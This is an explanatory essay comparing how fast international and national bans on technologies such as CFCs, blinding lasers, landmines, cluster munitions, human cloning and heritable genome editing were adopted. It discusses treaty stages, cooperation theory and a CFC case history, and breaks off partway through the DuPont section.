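# Why some technology bans arrive quickly while others stall for decades

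## What counts as a ban and how its speed is measured

A technology ban is a binding national or international rule that forbids making, possessing or using a technology, either entirely or for a stated purpose. Governments have adopted such rules for some weapons, industrial chemicals and biological techniques, sometimes within months of the first warnings and sometimes only after decades.

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. By November the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, had adopted a treaty against cloning human beings. Banning cluster munitions took far longer. These are bombs, shells or rockets that open in the air and scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Seven governments proposed a prohibition in 1974, but states did not adopt a treaty until 2008.

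Four other technologies fall between these two: chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and spray-can gases that destroy the ozone layer; laser weapons that permanently blind people; anti-personnel landmines; and heritable genome editing, meaning changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that later generations would inherit.

### Four possible explanations

Several differences between these cases might account for the gap in speed. One is whether users had a substitute, meaning another product or method that does most of the same job, so that they lose little by giving up the original. Another is industry concentration, or how far production is limited to a few firms or countries. When there are few producers, a ban needs the consent of fewer parties, though they may also find it easier to resist together. A third is verifiability, which is how reliably outsiders can detect a breach.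 A fourth is salience, the attention that the public and officials pay to a threat, which can be much greater or much smaller than the threat warrants.

Some researchers and politicians now want to ban parts of artificial intelligence, so the earlier cases are of practical interest. Their proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, or superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. How much history can help them is debatable. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many technologies that governments and firms had delayed or dropped, but concludes that AI lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible.

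### Bans, declarations and national laws

Many of Maas's examples are not bans. Engineers gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft because of cost and risk, with no rule against building them. A moratorium counts, because it is a ban that lasts for a limited time or until a stated condition is met. So does a pre-emptive ban, which governments agree to before the technology is widely used. Pre-emptive bans on weapons are rare. According to Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, the 1995 agreement on lasers was the first since 1868 to prohibit a weapon before anyone had used it on the battlefield. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and took part in the negotiations.

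Bans also differ in what they forbid. States that join the laser agreement may not use or transfer blinding lasers, but they may make and store them. Parties to the cluster munitions treaty may not use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer the weapons. The CFC agreement, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, originally required industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s, and governments did not agree to eliminate it until 1990. The protocol counts as a ban from 1987 only in the sense that it forbade consumption above a limit.

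A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates legal rights and duties. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments often call a text a "declaration" because they want to state an aspiration without binding themselves. But some declarations are treaties, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, so whether a declaration is binding depends on what the parties intended. The distinction matters for cloning because the only worldwide text on the subject, the United Nations declaration of 2005, is not binding.

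A national law binds people within one country, and a parliament can pass it without waiting for other countries. Borrie's history of the cluster munitions treaty, *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), records that Belgium was the first state to outlaw anti-personnel mines, in March 1995, and cluster munitions, in early 2006. A treaty banning each weapon followed two to three years later. A ban therefore seems to arrive sooner if it is dated from the first national law rather than from the treaty.

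### The stages of a treaty

Someone, usually a government, first proposes a treaty. Delegates negotiate a text, and the negotiating states then adopt it, which settles the final wording but binds nobody. Governments next sign the treaty. If it also requires ratification, signing does not bind them either, but from then on they must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound. The interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. States that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

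The last stage is entry into force, the date on which the treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it. Most large treaties require a set number of ratifications. The laser agreement needed twenty, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that it took effect six months after the twentieth. Some treaties add a harder test, called a minimum participation clause. The Montreal Protocol had one. According to *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the treaty record of the Centre for International Law (CIL) in Singapore, the protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven parties had joined and together accounted for two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, so the date would have slipped without the largest consumers.

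### The CCW and the consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, or CCW, is part of the history of all three weapons (lasers, landmines and cluster munitions). It has a framework of general provisions and a set of protocols, each a binding agreement on a particular kind of weapon. The first three protocols dealt with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, with mines and booby traps, and with incendiary weapons. A state joins by accepting at least two protocols. When a new weapon appears, governments can add a protocol without negotiating a whole treaty again, as they did for lasers in 1995.

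CCW members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. An ordinary treaty conference can adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, unless the states present choose another procedure. In January 1995 the United States was the only delegation to oppose any protocol on blinding lasers, which could have been enough to block one. The US government changed its policy on 1 September, and the conference adopted the protocol six weeks later.

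No such change happened with cluster munitions. Borrie names Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States among the possessors that opposed a strong protocol. The Acronym Institute reports that in 2006 CCW members could agree only to convene a group of experts. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo to negotiate outside the CCW, where no opponent had a veto. A consensus rule can delay a ban for years, but the laser case suggests that it causes little delay once the main objector drops its opposition.

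### Three clocks

With so many stages, "how long did the ban take?" has several honest answers. Three measures are useful:

- The warning clock runs from the first credible warning to the entry into force of a binding international rule.
- The proposal clock runs from the first formal proposal of a treaty, or of text for one, to adoption.
- The negotiation clock runs from the start of the negotiation that succeeded to adoption.

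The dates of a treaty's adoption and entry into force are rarely disputed, because depositaries (the bodies that keep a treaty's official papers) record them. The date of the first credible warning is a judgement. A reasonable test is the first published finding or official statement that treated the harm as a practical possibility. For CFCs that is the June 1974 paper by the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland. For mines and cluster munitions it is a 1973 report by experts the ICRC had convened, and for lasers it is a draft resolution that Sweden and Switzerland put to a Red Cross conference in 1986. For cloning it is the announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep. For heritable editing it is 1982, when the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asserted a right to inherit genes that nobody has artificially altered.

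| Technology and rule | First warning | First proposal | Final talks begin | Adoption | Entry into force | Warning clock | Proposal clock | Negotiation clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs (global) | Jun 1974 | 1983 | Dec 1986 | 16 Sep 1987 | 1 Jan 1989 | 14½ years | about 4 years | 9 months |
| Blinding lasers (global) | 1986 | Aug 1994 | Jan 1995 | 13 Oct 1995 | 30 Jul 1998 | about 12 years | 14 months | 9 months |
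| Landmines (global) | 1973 | 1974 | Oct 1996 | 18 Sep 1997 | 1 Mar 1999 | about 26 years | 23 years | about 1 year |
| Cluster munitions (global) | 1973 | 1974 | Feb 2007 | 30 May 2008 | 1 Aug 2010 | about 37 years | 34 years | 15 months |
| Human cloning (Council of Europe) | Feb 1997 | 1997 | 1997 | 6 Nov 1997 | 1 Mar 2001 | 4 years | under 9 months | under 9 months |
| Human cloning (global) | Feb 1997 | Aug 2001 | none succeeded | no treaty | none | open after 29 years | open after 25 years | none |
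| Heritable editing (Council of Europe) | Jan 1982 | Jun 1991 | Mar 1992 | 19 Nov 1996 | 1 Dec 1999 | about 18 years | about 5 years | 4 years 8 months |
| Heritable editing (global) | Jan 1982 | none | none | no treaty | none | open after 44 years | none | none |

CIL's record gives the two Montreal dates, and the depositary record in the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* confirms when the laser ban took effect. The Council of Europe is the depositary for both regional treaties. The Council's rule on heritable editing is one article of a broad convention on human rights and biomedicine, which helps explain why the convention took so long to negotiate.

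The order of the six completed bans is the same on the warning clock and the proposal clock, with cloning fastest and cluster munitions slowest. On the negotiation clock, heritable editing falls from fourth place to last, and the other five range from less than nine months to fifteen. Once the right negotiation had begun, the cluster munitions ban took only about six months longer than the laser ban. Before that, diplomats had waited more than three decades on cluster munitions and about eight years on lasers, while the Council of Europe hardly waited at all on cloning. The large differences in speed therefore arise mostly before the final talks open.

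Measuring only the time spent in negotiations makes bans look faster than they were, because it leaves out the rounds that failed, including the 1970s conferences at which cluster munitions dropped off the agenda for 27 years. The length of the talks was also partly a choice. The 46 states that endorsed the Oslo Declaration in February 2007 promised to finish by the end of 2008, so governments that could not accept that pace had good reason to stay away.

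The proposal clock also depends on which proposal is counted as the first. Sweden had been asking for a prohibition of blinding lasers since 1986, and counting from that year gives nine years instead of fourteen months and moves lasers from second place to fourth. The seven-state paper of 1974 covered mines as well as cluster munitions, but its provisions on mines stopped short of a total ban. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, takes a 1996 General Assembly resolution as the first official proposal on mines, and adoption took about nine months from that date. Bennett also traces the idea of a cluster munitions treaty only to the early 2000s, which seems too late, since the 1974 paper already contained a draft rule against cluster warheads that scatter small fragments. The warning clock has the same problem with heritable editing. The wait for a global rule is eleven years instead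 of forty-four if it is counted from April 2015, when researchers in China reported the first edited human embryos.

Even so, Bennett's wider finding fits the table. He interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts, studied ten arms control treaties, and concluded that most such treaties take decades to develop and need a political opening before the preparatory work can be used. His sample favours treaties that many states have ratified, so it is better evidence about the wait before ideas succeed than about why others fail.

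Governments that agree on a text quickly do not necessarily ratify it quickly, so ranking the six treaties by the time from adoption to entry into force gives yet another order. The cloning treaty was the quickest to reach adoption but the slowest to enter into force afterwards, taking forty months even though it needed only five ratifications. The landmine treaty needed forty ratifications and took effect after seventeen months.

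### Speed and effect

None of these ways of measuring speed shows whether a ban works. The laser protocol was completed quickly partly because it left out a ban on production. Doswald-Beck reports that ten states wanted one, but four objected that it would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Bennett found a similar trade-off in the treaties he studied, where verification provisions made a text harder to complete but seemed to make the treaty stronger in the long run.

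A ban's reach also depends on which states join it. By 2019 the Montreal Protocol had 198 parties, while several of the largest users and producers of cluster munitions had stayed out of the Oslo talks. A ban can change behaviour before it binds anyone. The United States Army received orders to stop its rifle-mounted laser programme eight days before the laser protocol was adopted and almost three years before it entered into force. But Bennett observes that landmines and cluster munitions have regained military value in the war in Ukraine, which weakens the restraint their treaties had helped to build.

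## What theories of cooperation and arms control predict

Most of the delay in the six cases came before the final talks opened, while governments were still deciding whether they wanted a ban. Theories of international cooperation deal mainly with that decision. They explain which bans states will accept and keep, but explain little about how many years acceptance takes. Using them to predict speed requires assuming that the bans governments find easiest to accept also tend to come soonest.

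### Self-enforcing agreements

No authority can force a sovereign state to join a treaty. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1997) therefore looks for self-enforcing agreements, which no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

Suppose ten identical countries use a harmful technology. Each one that abstains gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1, but loses 4 by doing so. Abstaining therefore leaves a country 3 worse off, whatever the others do. Yet if all ten abstain, each gains 10 and loses 4, so it ends up 6 better off than if none had. A country that carries on while the other nine abstain does better still, because it gains 9 and loses nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does best for itself by refusing to cooperate, but all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

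In Barrett's model, a treaty only partly solves the problem of free riding, because its members' threat to resume using the technology if anyone leaves is not always believable. Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that abstains loses 4 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten join and one leaves, the remaining nine still get 9 − 4 = 5 each by abstaining, and would get nothing if they all resumed, so the deserter can expect them to go on abstaining. With five members the threat works. If one leaves, the other four get 4 − 4 = 0 by abstaining, so they have no reason to continue, and the deserter loses the 1 it was getting as a member. The treaty therefore settles at five members, the smallest whole number above the ratio of loss to benefit. Each outsider gets 5 and each member gets 1, and the ten countries together gain 30 out of a possible 60.

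Once the cost rises to 9, a treaty of all ten countries holds together, because a single departure would leave the other nine with nothing to gain from continuing. But each country ends up only 1 better off than with no treaty. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain cooperation among all the world's countries only when the total gains from cooperating are small.

Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol and its benefits were large, which makes it an apparent counterexample. Barrett argues that the benefits of banning ozone-depleting chemicals were so large relative to the cost that every industrial country would have wanted to do it alone. The treaty itself brought in poorer countries and kept production from moving to states outside it.

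A good substitute can lead a country to abstain whatever the others do. If the substitute cuts the cost of abstaining from 4 to 0.8, a country that abstains alone is 0.2 better off. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* likewise lists reasonable substitutes for CFCs among the conditions that made the ozone problem easier to solve.

### Trade penalties and tipping points

Where no cheap substitute exists, members can make staying out less attractive, for example by refusing to trade with outsiders. Suppose each member's refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5 and leaves the member's own payoff unchanged. The table gives one country's payoff from each choice.

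| Other countries abstaining | Abstain, at a cost of 4 | Carry on, no penalty | Carry on, members refuse to trade | Abstain, at a cost of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 4.5 | 9.2 |

If six other countries are in the treaty, a country facing the trade penalty gets 3 whether it joins or not. If seven are in, it gets 4 by joining and 3.5 by staying out, and the advantage of joining grows with each additional member. The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each country wants to do what it expects the others to do. The two stable outcomes are that no country joins and that every country joins.

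Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) work out the general case in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*. In this simple version, the tipping point is the net loss from abstaining alone (3) divided by the harm from each refusal to trade (0.5), or six. A penalty can be too weak to create a tipping point. If each refusal did only 0.3 of harm, nine refusals would do 2.7, less than the 3 a country gains by not abstaining, and the dilemma would remain.

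Even a strong penalty is risky because outsiders may retaliate, and Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that any promise not to retaliate would be believable. If outsiders also refuse to trade with members, again at 0.5 per refusal, a country gains from joining only if at least eight others join. It can't be sure how many will, and if each of the other nine has an even chance of joining, it should expect only four or five partners.

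A minimum participation clause removes much of this uncertainty. If the treaty binds no country until eight have ratified it, a country can ratify early without risking abstaining in a group that is too small. Once eight have joined, the last two do better by joining too. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory games, groups that linked trade to cooperation under such a rule coordinated more reliably, though fewer groups chose to link the two. Barrett (2016) concludes more generally that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination.

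The Montreal Protocol combined such a clause with a ban on trading CFCs with non-members. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that the trade threat was credible because carrying it out would also have kept production from shifting abroad. He is less hopeful about other problems, because penalties usually become less credible as they become more severe, and countries that regard a treaty as unfair may respond with a trade war.

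The model also assumes that everyone can see who is abstaining. If a country could hide its use of the technology, it could join the ban, avoid the trade penalty and keep using the technology. The scheme therefore works only if compliance can be verified, and trade penalties cannot replace verification.

### The traits of weapons that states have banned

Barrett takes costs and benefits as given. Arms control scholars have tried to explain where those costs and benefits come from by comparing weapons that states restricted with weapons they kept.

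Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons*, names six traits that affect whether a weapon tolerates or resists regulation, and puts effectiveness first. A weapon can be effective because it reaches enemies other weapons cannot, or because it can win battles and wars. Incendiary weapons, for example, reach soldiers inside fortifications, and states have limited their use near civilians while leaving them lawful against troops.

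Novelty, the second trait, has had no consistent effect. States accepted early limits on gas and aerial bombing but resisted them on submarines, nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. Deployment, meaning how far armed forces have acquired a weapon and built it into their operations, has a clearer effect. Governments are more willing to give up weapons they have not yet fielded, although Watts cites landmines and cluster munitions as evidence that campaigners can eventually win bans on widely deployed weapons too.

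Medical compatibility means that field hospitals can treat the wounds a weapon causes. States have mostly tolerated weapons that cause ordinary physical trauma, but have readily banned fragments that X-rays cannot detect. The last two traits are disruptiveness, a weapon's capacity to upset the social or military order, and notoriety, the public disapproval it attracts. Notoriety helps a ban, but powerful states often try to restrict disruptive weapons and rarely succeed.

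In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) looks only at bans, and counts one as successful if states enacted it and it limited the weapon's use. She lists eight traits that seem to make success more likely:

- The weapon causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.
- It is inherently indiscriminate.
- It is ineffective.
- Other means exist to achieve the same military objective.
- The ban is clear and narrow.
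- An earlier rule already covers the weapon or a similar one.
- The public is concerned and civil society is engaged.
- Enough states are committed, including those that make or use the weapon.

Crootof gives little weight to the first trait, since advocates have claimed it for nearly every weapon they wanted to ban. The eighth nearly restates the outcome, because a ban that the main users support has already overcome its largest obstacle. The third and fourth are more informative. She finds that most failed bans concerned weapons that were extremely effective and, at the time, the only means of doing a certain job. The ban on blinding lasers, by contrast, still let armies use lasers that dazzle temporarily.

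She calls public concern "far from decisive" and cites nuclear weapons, where decades of campaigning had produced no ban. States adopted a treaty banning them in 2017, but without any of the countries that have them, so it would fail her test of success.

Crootof later combined her list with Watts's in an article for Lawfare. Two of the conditions on the merged list are that the weapon is familiar enough for its effects to be well understood and that armed forces have not yet adopted it. Each makes a ban more likely to succeed, but they conflict, and few weapons meet both for long.

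*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reduces the factors behind successful arms control to whether states want restraint and whether they can achieve it. In deciding whether they want it, governments weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, and military value usually counts for more. Horribleness includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of setting off a crisis or an arms race.

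Whether states can achieve restraint depends on four things. The rule must be clear, so complete bans have generally lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. States must be able to comply in practice. They tried to limit submarine warfare in the early twentieth century, but the limits collapsed once commanders found them unworkable in war. States must also be able to verify one another's conduct, through inspections or by their own means, such as satellites. A ban is also easier if few states have to agree. Scharre and Lamberth add that fear of retaliation does more than a rule's legal status to make armies follow it.

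These criteria all come from the same small set of famous weapons that they are meant to explain, so a good fit with those weapons is not an independent test. A new technology, such as autonomous weapons, provides a better test. Crootof found only one favourable trait for autonomous weapons, an active campaign. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also expected states to resist specific rules, mainly because they were uncertain how effective the weapons would be.

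### Why new technologies get weak rules

In *A theory of international technology regulation*, the political scientist Rabitz (2025) examines why international rules on technology tend to be weak at first and unambitious later. Uncertainty is central to his theory.

When a technology is new, governments do not know how dangerous or profitable it will be, and they disagree about what a treaty would gain them. The few countries with most of the ability to make and use it expect most of the benefits and want permissive rules, while the rest expect mainly risks and want strict ones. Rabitz argues that the result is usually a declaration or a set of guidelines.

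Both problems ease as knowledge improves and the technology spreads, so binding rules become more feasible. But by then industries, laws and habits have formed around the technology, which makes it hard to change course. Rabitz calls this lock-in. The early guidelines add to it, because governments tend to turn existing rules into law instead of writing better ones.

Nuclear power is one example. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states adopted two conventions within a year. Despite worldwide attention to the disaster, the conventions largely made existing practice binding. They dealt with warning other countries and helping them after an accident, and did nothing to prevent one. Synthetic biology (the redesign of living things) is at an earlier stage, with non-binding guidance and no treaty of its own.

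Two cases can illustrate a theory but not test it, and Rabitz has to rely on what states would have agreed to without lock-in, which nobody can observe. He allows for exceptions when states with opposed interests agree by trading concessions on unrelated issues. The pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers is harder to reconcile with his theory because it was a binding rule on a new technology.

### Stigma and grafting

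All these accounts assume that a state's interests are set before negotiations begin. Constructivist scholars of international relations hold that interests depend partly on shared ideas about how a respectable state behaves. On this view, a ban can come about because governments change what they want, even if the weapon and its price stay the same.

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that states singled out poison gas because its use was stigmatised as uncivilised. He held that neither the cruelty of gas nor its military limitations can explain this, since other weapons are as cruel and armies have adopted others with serious drawbacks. Once a stigma is strong enough, officials stop weighing the weapon against other options.

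In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), a study of the landmine campaign, Price describes how campaigners stigmatise a weapon. They publicise the harm it does, build networks across countries, and connect it to something people already condemn. Price calls this last step grafting. Campaigners cannot graft a stigma onto whatever they like, because success depends on which older norms are available. Campaigners against gas, for example, could draw on the ancient prohibition on poison. Campaigners also demand that governments justify themselves in public, so that those who want to keep a weapon have to prove they need it.

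Scharre and Lamberth, whose analysis starts from military value, accept part of this. They find no logical reason why death by poison should be worse than many other deaths in war, yet the ban on poison has lasted across regions and cultures. By their account, a new ban is easier when it builds on an old one.

If norms matter, the skill of the people who promote them matters too. In *How not to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier successful campaigns and judged its strategy poor. This implies that the same technology might be banned early or not at all, depending on how its opponents argue.

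It is hard to tell whether stigma or fear of retaliation has kept armies from using chemical weapons. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could reply in kind, and Scharre and Lamberth take this as evidence that fear of retaliation was the real restraint. According to figures Watts cites, armies used chemical weapons in only six of the twentieth century's hundreds of armed conflicts. That seems to support Price's emphasis on stigma, but many armies in the other conflicts had no chemical weapons.

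### Where the predictions conflict

Applied to the four factors, the theories give the following predictions. Several are inferences, since not every theory addresses every factor.

| Theory | Good substitute | Concentrated production | Easy verification | High salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enforcing treaties | Much faster; countries may act alone | Faster, because fewer countries must cooperate | Necessary, or members can cheat unseen | No effect unless it changes perceived benefits |
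| Traits of weapons | Faster; unique weapons resist bans | Depends on whether the main holders agree | Helpful; clear rules expose breaches | Helpful but not decisive |
| Value against horribleness | Faster, because the weapon is worth less | Faster, because fewer states must agree | Necessary, though formal inspections are not | Faster if the weapon seems horrible |
| Uncertainty and lock-in | Faster if it loosens lock-in | Slower or weaker, because interests diverge | No clear prediction | May speed up law without strengthening it |
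| Stigma and grafting | Helpful in arguing that nobody needs the weapon | Not decisive; norms can change what holders want | Less important once a stigma exists | Much faster if linked to an older taboo |

Theorists broadly agree about substitutes but disagree about concentration. Scharre and Lamberth expect a weapon in few hands to be easier to control, whereas Rabitz expects its few holders to oppose strong rules. Both effects could be real, in which case concentration alone may predict very little.

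Cost-benefit and constructivist accounts of salience call for different evidence. If attention works by raising the perceived benefits of a ban, the level of alarm should matter. But if Price's constructivist account is right, strong alarm with no older norm behind it could achieve less than milder alarm that fits an existing taboo.

Scholars disagree most sharply over whether a technology's high value always blocks a ban. Watts comes closest to saying that it does. He argues that states banned gas because it never seemed to offer enough military advantage. Crootof argues that gas proved useful in many situations and that states banned it anyway. Scharre and Lamberth agree with her, noting that even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which restrict their sight and breathing and worsen their aim.

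Judgements of a weapon's value can change after a ban. An army that has given up a weapon stops training with it and improves the alternatives, so the weapon comes to look dispensable. Crootof notes something similar with biological weapons, which military manuals now tend to describe as prohibited because they are indiscriminate, without mentioning the treaty. The finding that states ban only weapons of little value is therefore weaker than it sounds, unless someone measured that value before the ban.

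In Barrett's framework, no fixed level of value makes a ban impossible. If a technology is worth 4 to each country, a ban fails when the only inducement is a shared benefit of 1, but not when enough trading partners impose a penalty. For nuclear weapons, no inducement has yet been large enough to persuade every country that has them to accept a ban.

A fair test of whether military value prevents a ban would need a weapon that armies demonstrably valued, that had no full substitute, and that states banned anyway. Landmines and cluster munitions come closest. Binding treaties now prohibit both, but the United States, Russia and China, which had invested heavily in both weapons, did not join. Whether high value prevented a ban therefore depends on whether treaties without those states count as one.

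## Case history: CFCs

The countries that made and used most of the world's CFCs all joined the Montreal Protocol, giving up a product that was hard to match. Chemists working for General Motors identified CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. The gases do not burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers also used them in air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronic parts. The largest producer was the American chemical company DuPont, which sold them as Freon. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

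### From the first warning to the aerosol ban

In a June 1974 paper, Molina and Rowland described how CFCs could destroy ozone. The gases are so stable that they survive the lower atmosphere and drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. The danger to people was easy to explain, because ozone blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. According to a 1971 estimate, a 1 per cent loss of ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases a year.

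The two chemists called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), these products accounted for about half of the world's ozone-depleting emissions. DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science, and warned that CFCs supported $8 billion of economic activity a year and 200,000 American jobs. It also promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

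American shoppers began buying fewer aerosol sprays before Congress acted. In 1975 the household products maker Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFC propellants, and other large firms followed. Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in all non-essential aerosols, and US production of such aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent.

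This first ban came only four years after the warning and cost consumers almost nothing, because hydrocarbon propellants, pumps and roll-on sticks did the same job, often for less money. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands passed similar bans, but most of Europe kept filling spray cans with CFCs.

### The stall of the early 1980s

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the rules to other uses and eventually banning CFCs altogether. DuPont helped organise producers and users into a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. Maxwell and Briscoe think the lobby was hardly needed, because public interest had faded once CFCs were out of American spray cans.

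The science also seemed to be getting less alarming. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 per cent, but lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent in its reports of 1982 and 1983. The new Reagan administration disliked regulation, and in 1982 American delegates to international talks said that they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known what they knew now.

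The United States changed course in 1983 and proposed a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols. It already had such a ban, so the proposal would have required very little change at home. The European Community refused, and talks were deadlocked through 1984. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and exchange information but set no limit on CFCs.

### The ozone hole and the treaty

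Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. It had fallen by 40 per cent between 1957 and 1984. Atmospheric models had predicted only a slow decline over many decades. The British team blamed CFCs, though nobody had yet shown that they were the cause. NASA's satellite images soon made the "ozone hole" famous. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger, even if not a scientific one, and argue that it frightened people in a way a declining trend never could have.

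By the mid-1980s, DuPont's growing CFC sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the loss of aerosol sales. In June 1986 two of the company's scientists calculated that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating, so strict American rules looked likely whatever DuPont did.

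That September, DuPont came out in favour of an international limit. In a statement signed by the director of its Freon division, the company still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but now considered it "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" while research continued.

The final talks opened in December 1986. The United States wanted a 95 per cent cut in CFCs, and the European Community wanted a freeze. Negotiators settled on a 50 per cent cut and a separate freeze on halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. They adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

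Firm proof came just afterwards, when research aircraft flying over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, which linked CFCs directly to the hole. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere as well. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Three weeks before that announcement, its chairman, Richard Heckert, had said that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Maxwell and Briscoe consider the reversal less sudden than it looked, because DuPont had been moving towards substitutes since 1986.

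### Which came first, the substitutes or the treaty?

When countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol, substitutes for CFCs were already available for spray cans. Chemists also knew of promising compounds for refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, but nobody was making them for those uses on a large scale. Many accounts explain the protocol by saying that substitutes already existed, which is only partly true for these other products.

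DuPont spent about $70 million researching CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). The company found several candidates, but they were too toxic or too expensive, and it stopped funding the programme in the early 1980s. Heckert later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

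It is uncertain how much more expensive the substitutes would have been. Maxwell and Briscoe report a projected price of 5 to 10 times that of CFCs, while a team of international experts convened by the EPA in 1987 estimated production costs at only 3 to 5 times. At either figure, most manufacturers would not have switched voluntarily while their competitors kept using CFCs, but a rule forcing all of them to switch would have cost consumers little. For example, if a refrigerator contained a kilogram of CFCs, which cost about $1.50 at the time, a substitute at ten times the price would have added $13.50 to the cost of the appliance, an increase most buyers would hardly notice.

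DuPont said in a 1986 statement that neither the market nor regulation had provided a reason to commercialise alternatives to CFCs, but that with the right incentives they could be on sale in volume in about five years. The company needed that time to test them for toxicity, build factories and adapt equipment. This estimate made a ban look feasible to governments before the products existed.

In a 2021 working paper, *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, the economist Eugenie Dugoua compares molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. After governments signed the Montreal Protocol, patents on the CFC substitutes rose by 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500 per cent. In the published version, Dugoua (2025) argues that this contradicts the usual account that substitutes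 were ready-made. It also counts against the game-theoretic prediction that states reach agreement only when the costs are already low.

DuPont's spending fits her account. The company revived its research in 1986, when a treaty was expected but not yet signed, then spent over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. Producers pooled their toxicity tests to save time. In 1988 the industry did not expect to make HFC-134a, the main new refrigerant, on a commercial scale before 1993. A year later DuPont promised it by the end of 1990. Car makers had helped by announcing that they would adopt the chemical before regulators had approved it.

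Patents and articles measure research activity, however, and cannot show whether governments would have signed without the discoveries of the 1970s. Most likely, early research prompted by the first ozone scare made a treaty look affordable, and the treaty then created the market that made large-scale production of substitutes worthwhile. Anyone testing whether substitutes predict the speed of a ban will therefore overestimate how easy this one looked in 1986 if they go by the cheap alternatives of the 1990s.

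Governments and DuPont also did not foresee which substitutes would matter most. Electronics firms switched to cleaning with water, or redesigned their soldering so that the parts needed no cleaning, which undercut DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC business. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15 per cent of the uses that once relied on ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to the fluorinated replacements sold by DuPont and its rivals. For the rest, users adopted other technologies, contained and reused the chemicals, or did without.

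### Why DuPont gained and ICI resisted

Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated CFC production, so a change of position by one of them could make a large difference. Falkner credits DuPont with single-handedly breaking the industry's united front in 1986. But knowing that an industry is concentrated doesn't help predict which position a company will take. The leading American and European producers at first took opposite ones.

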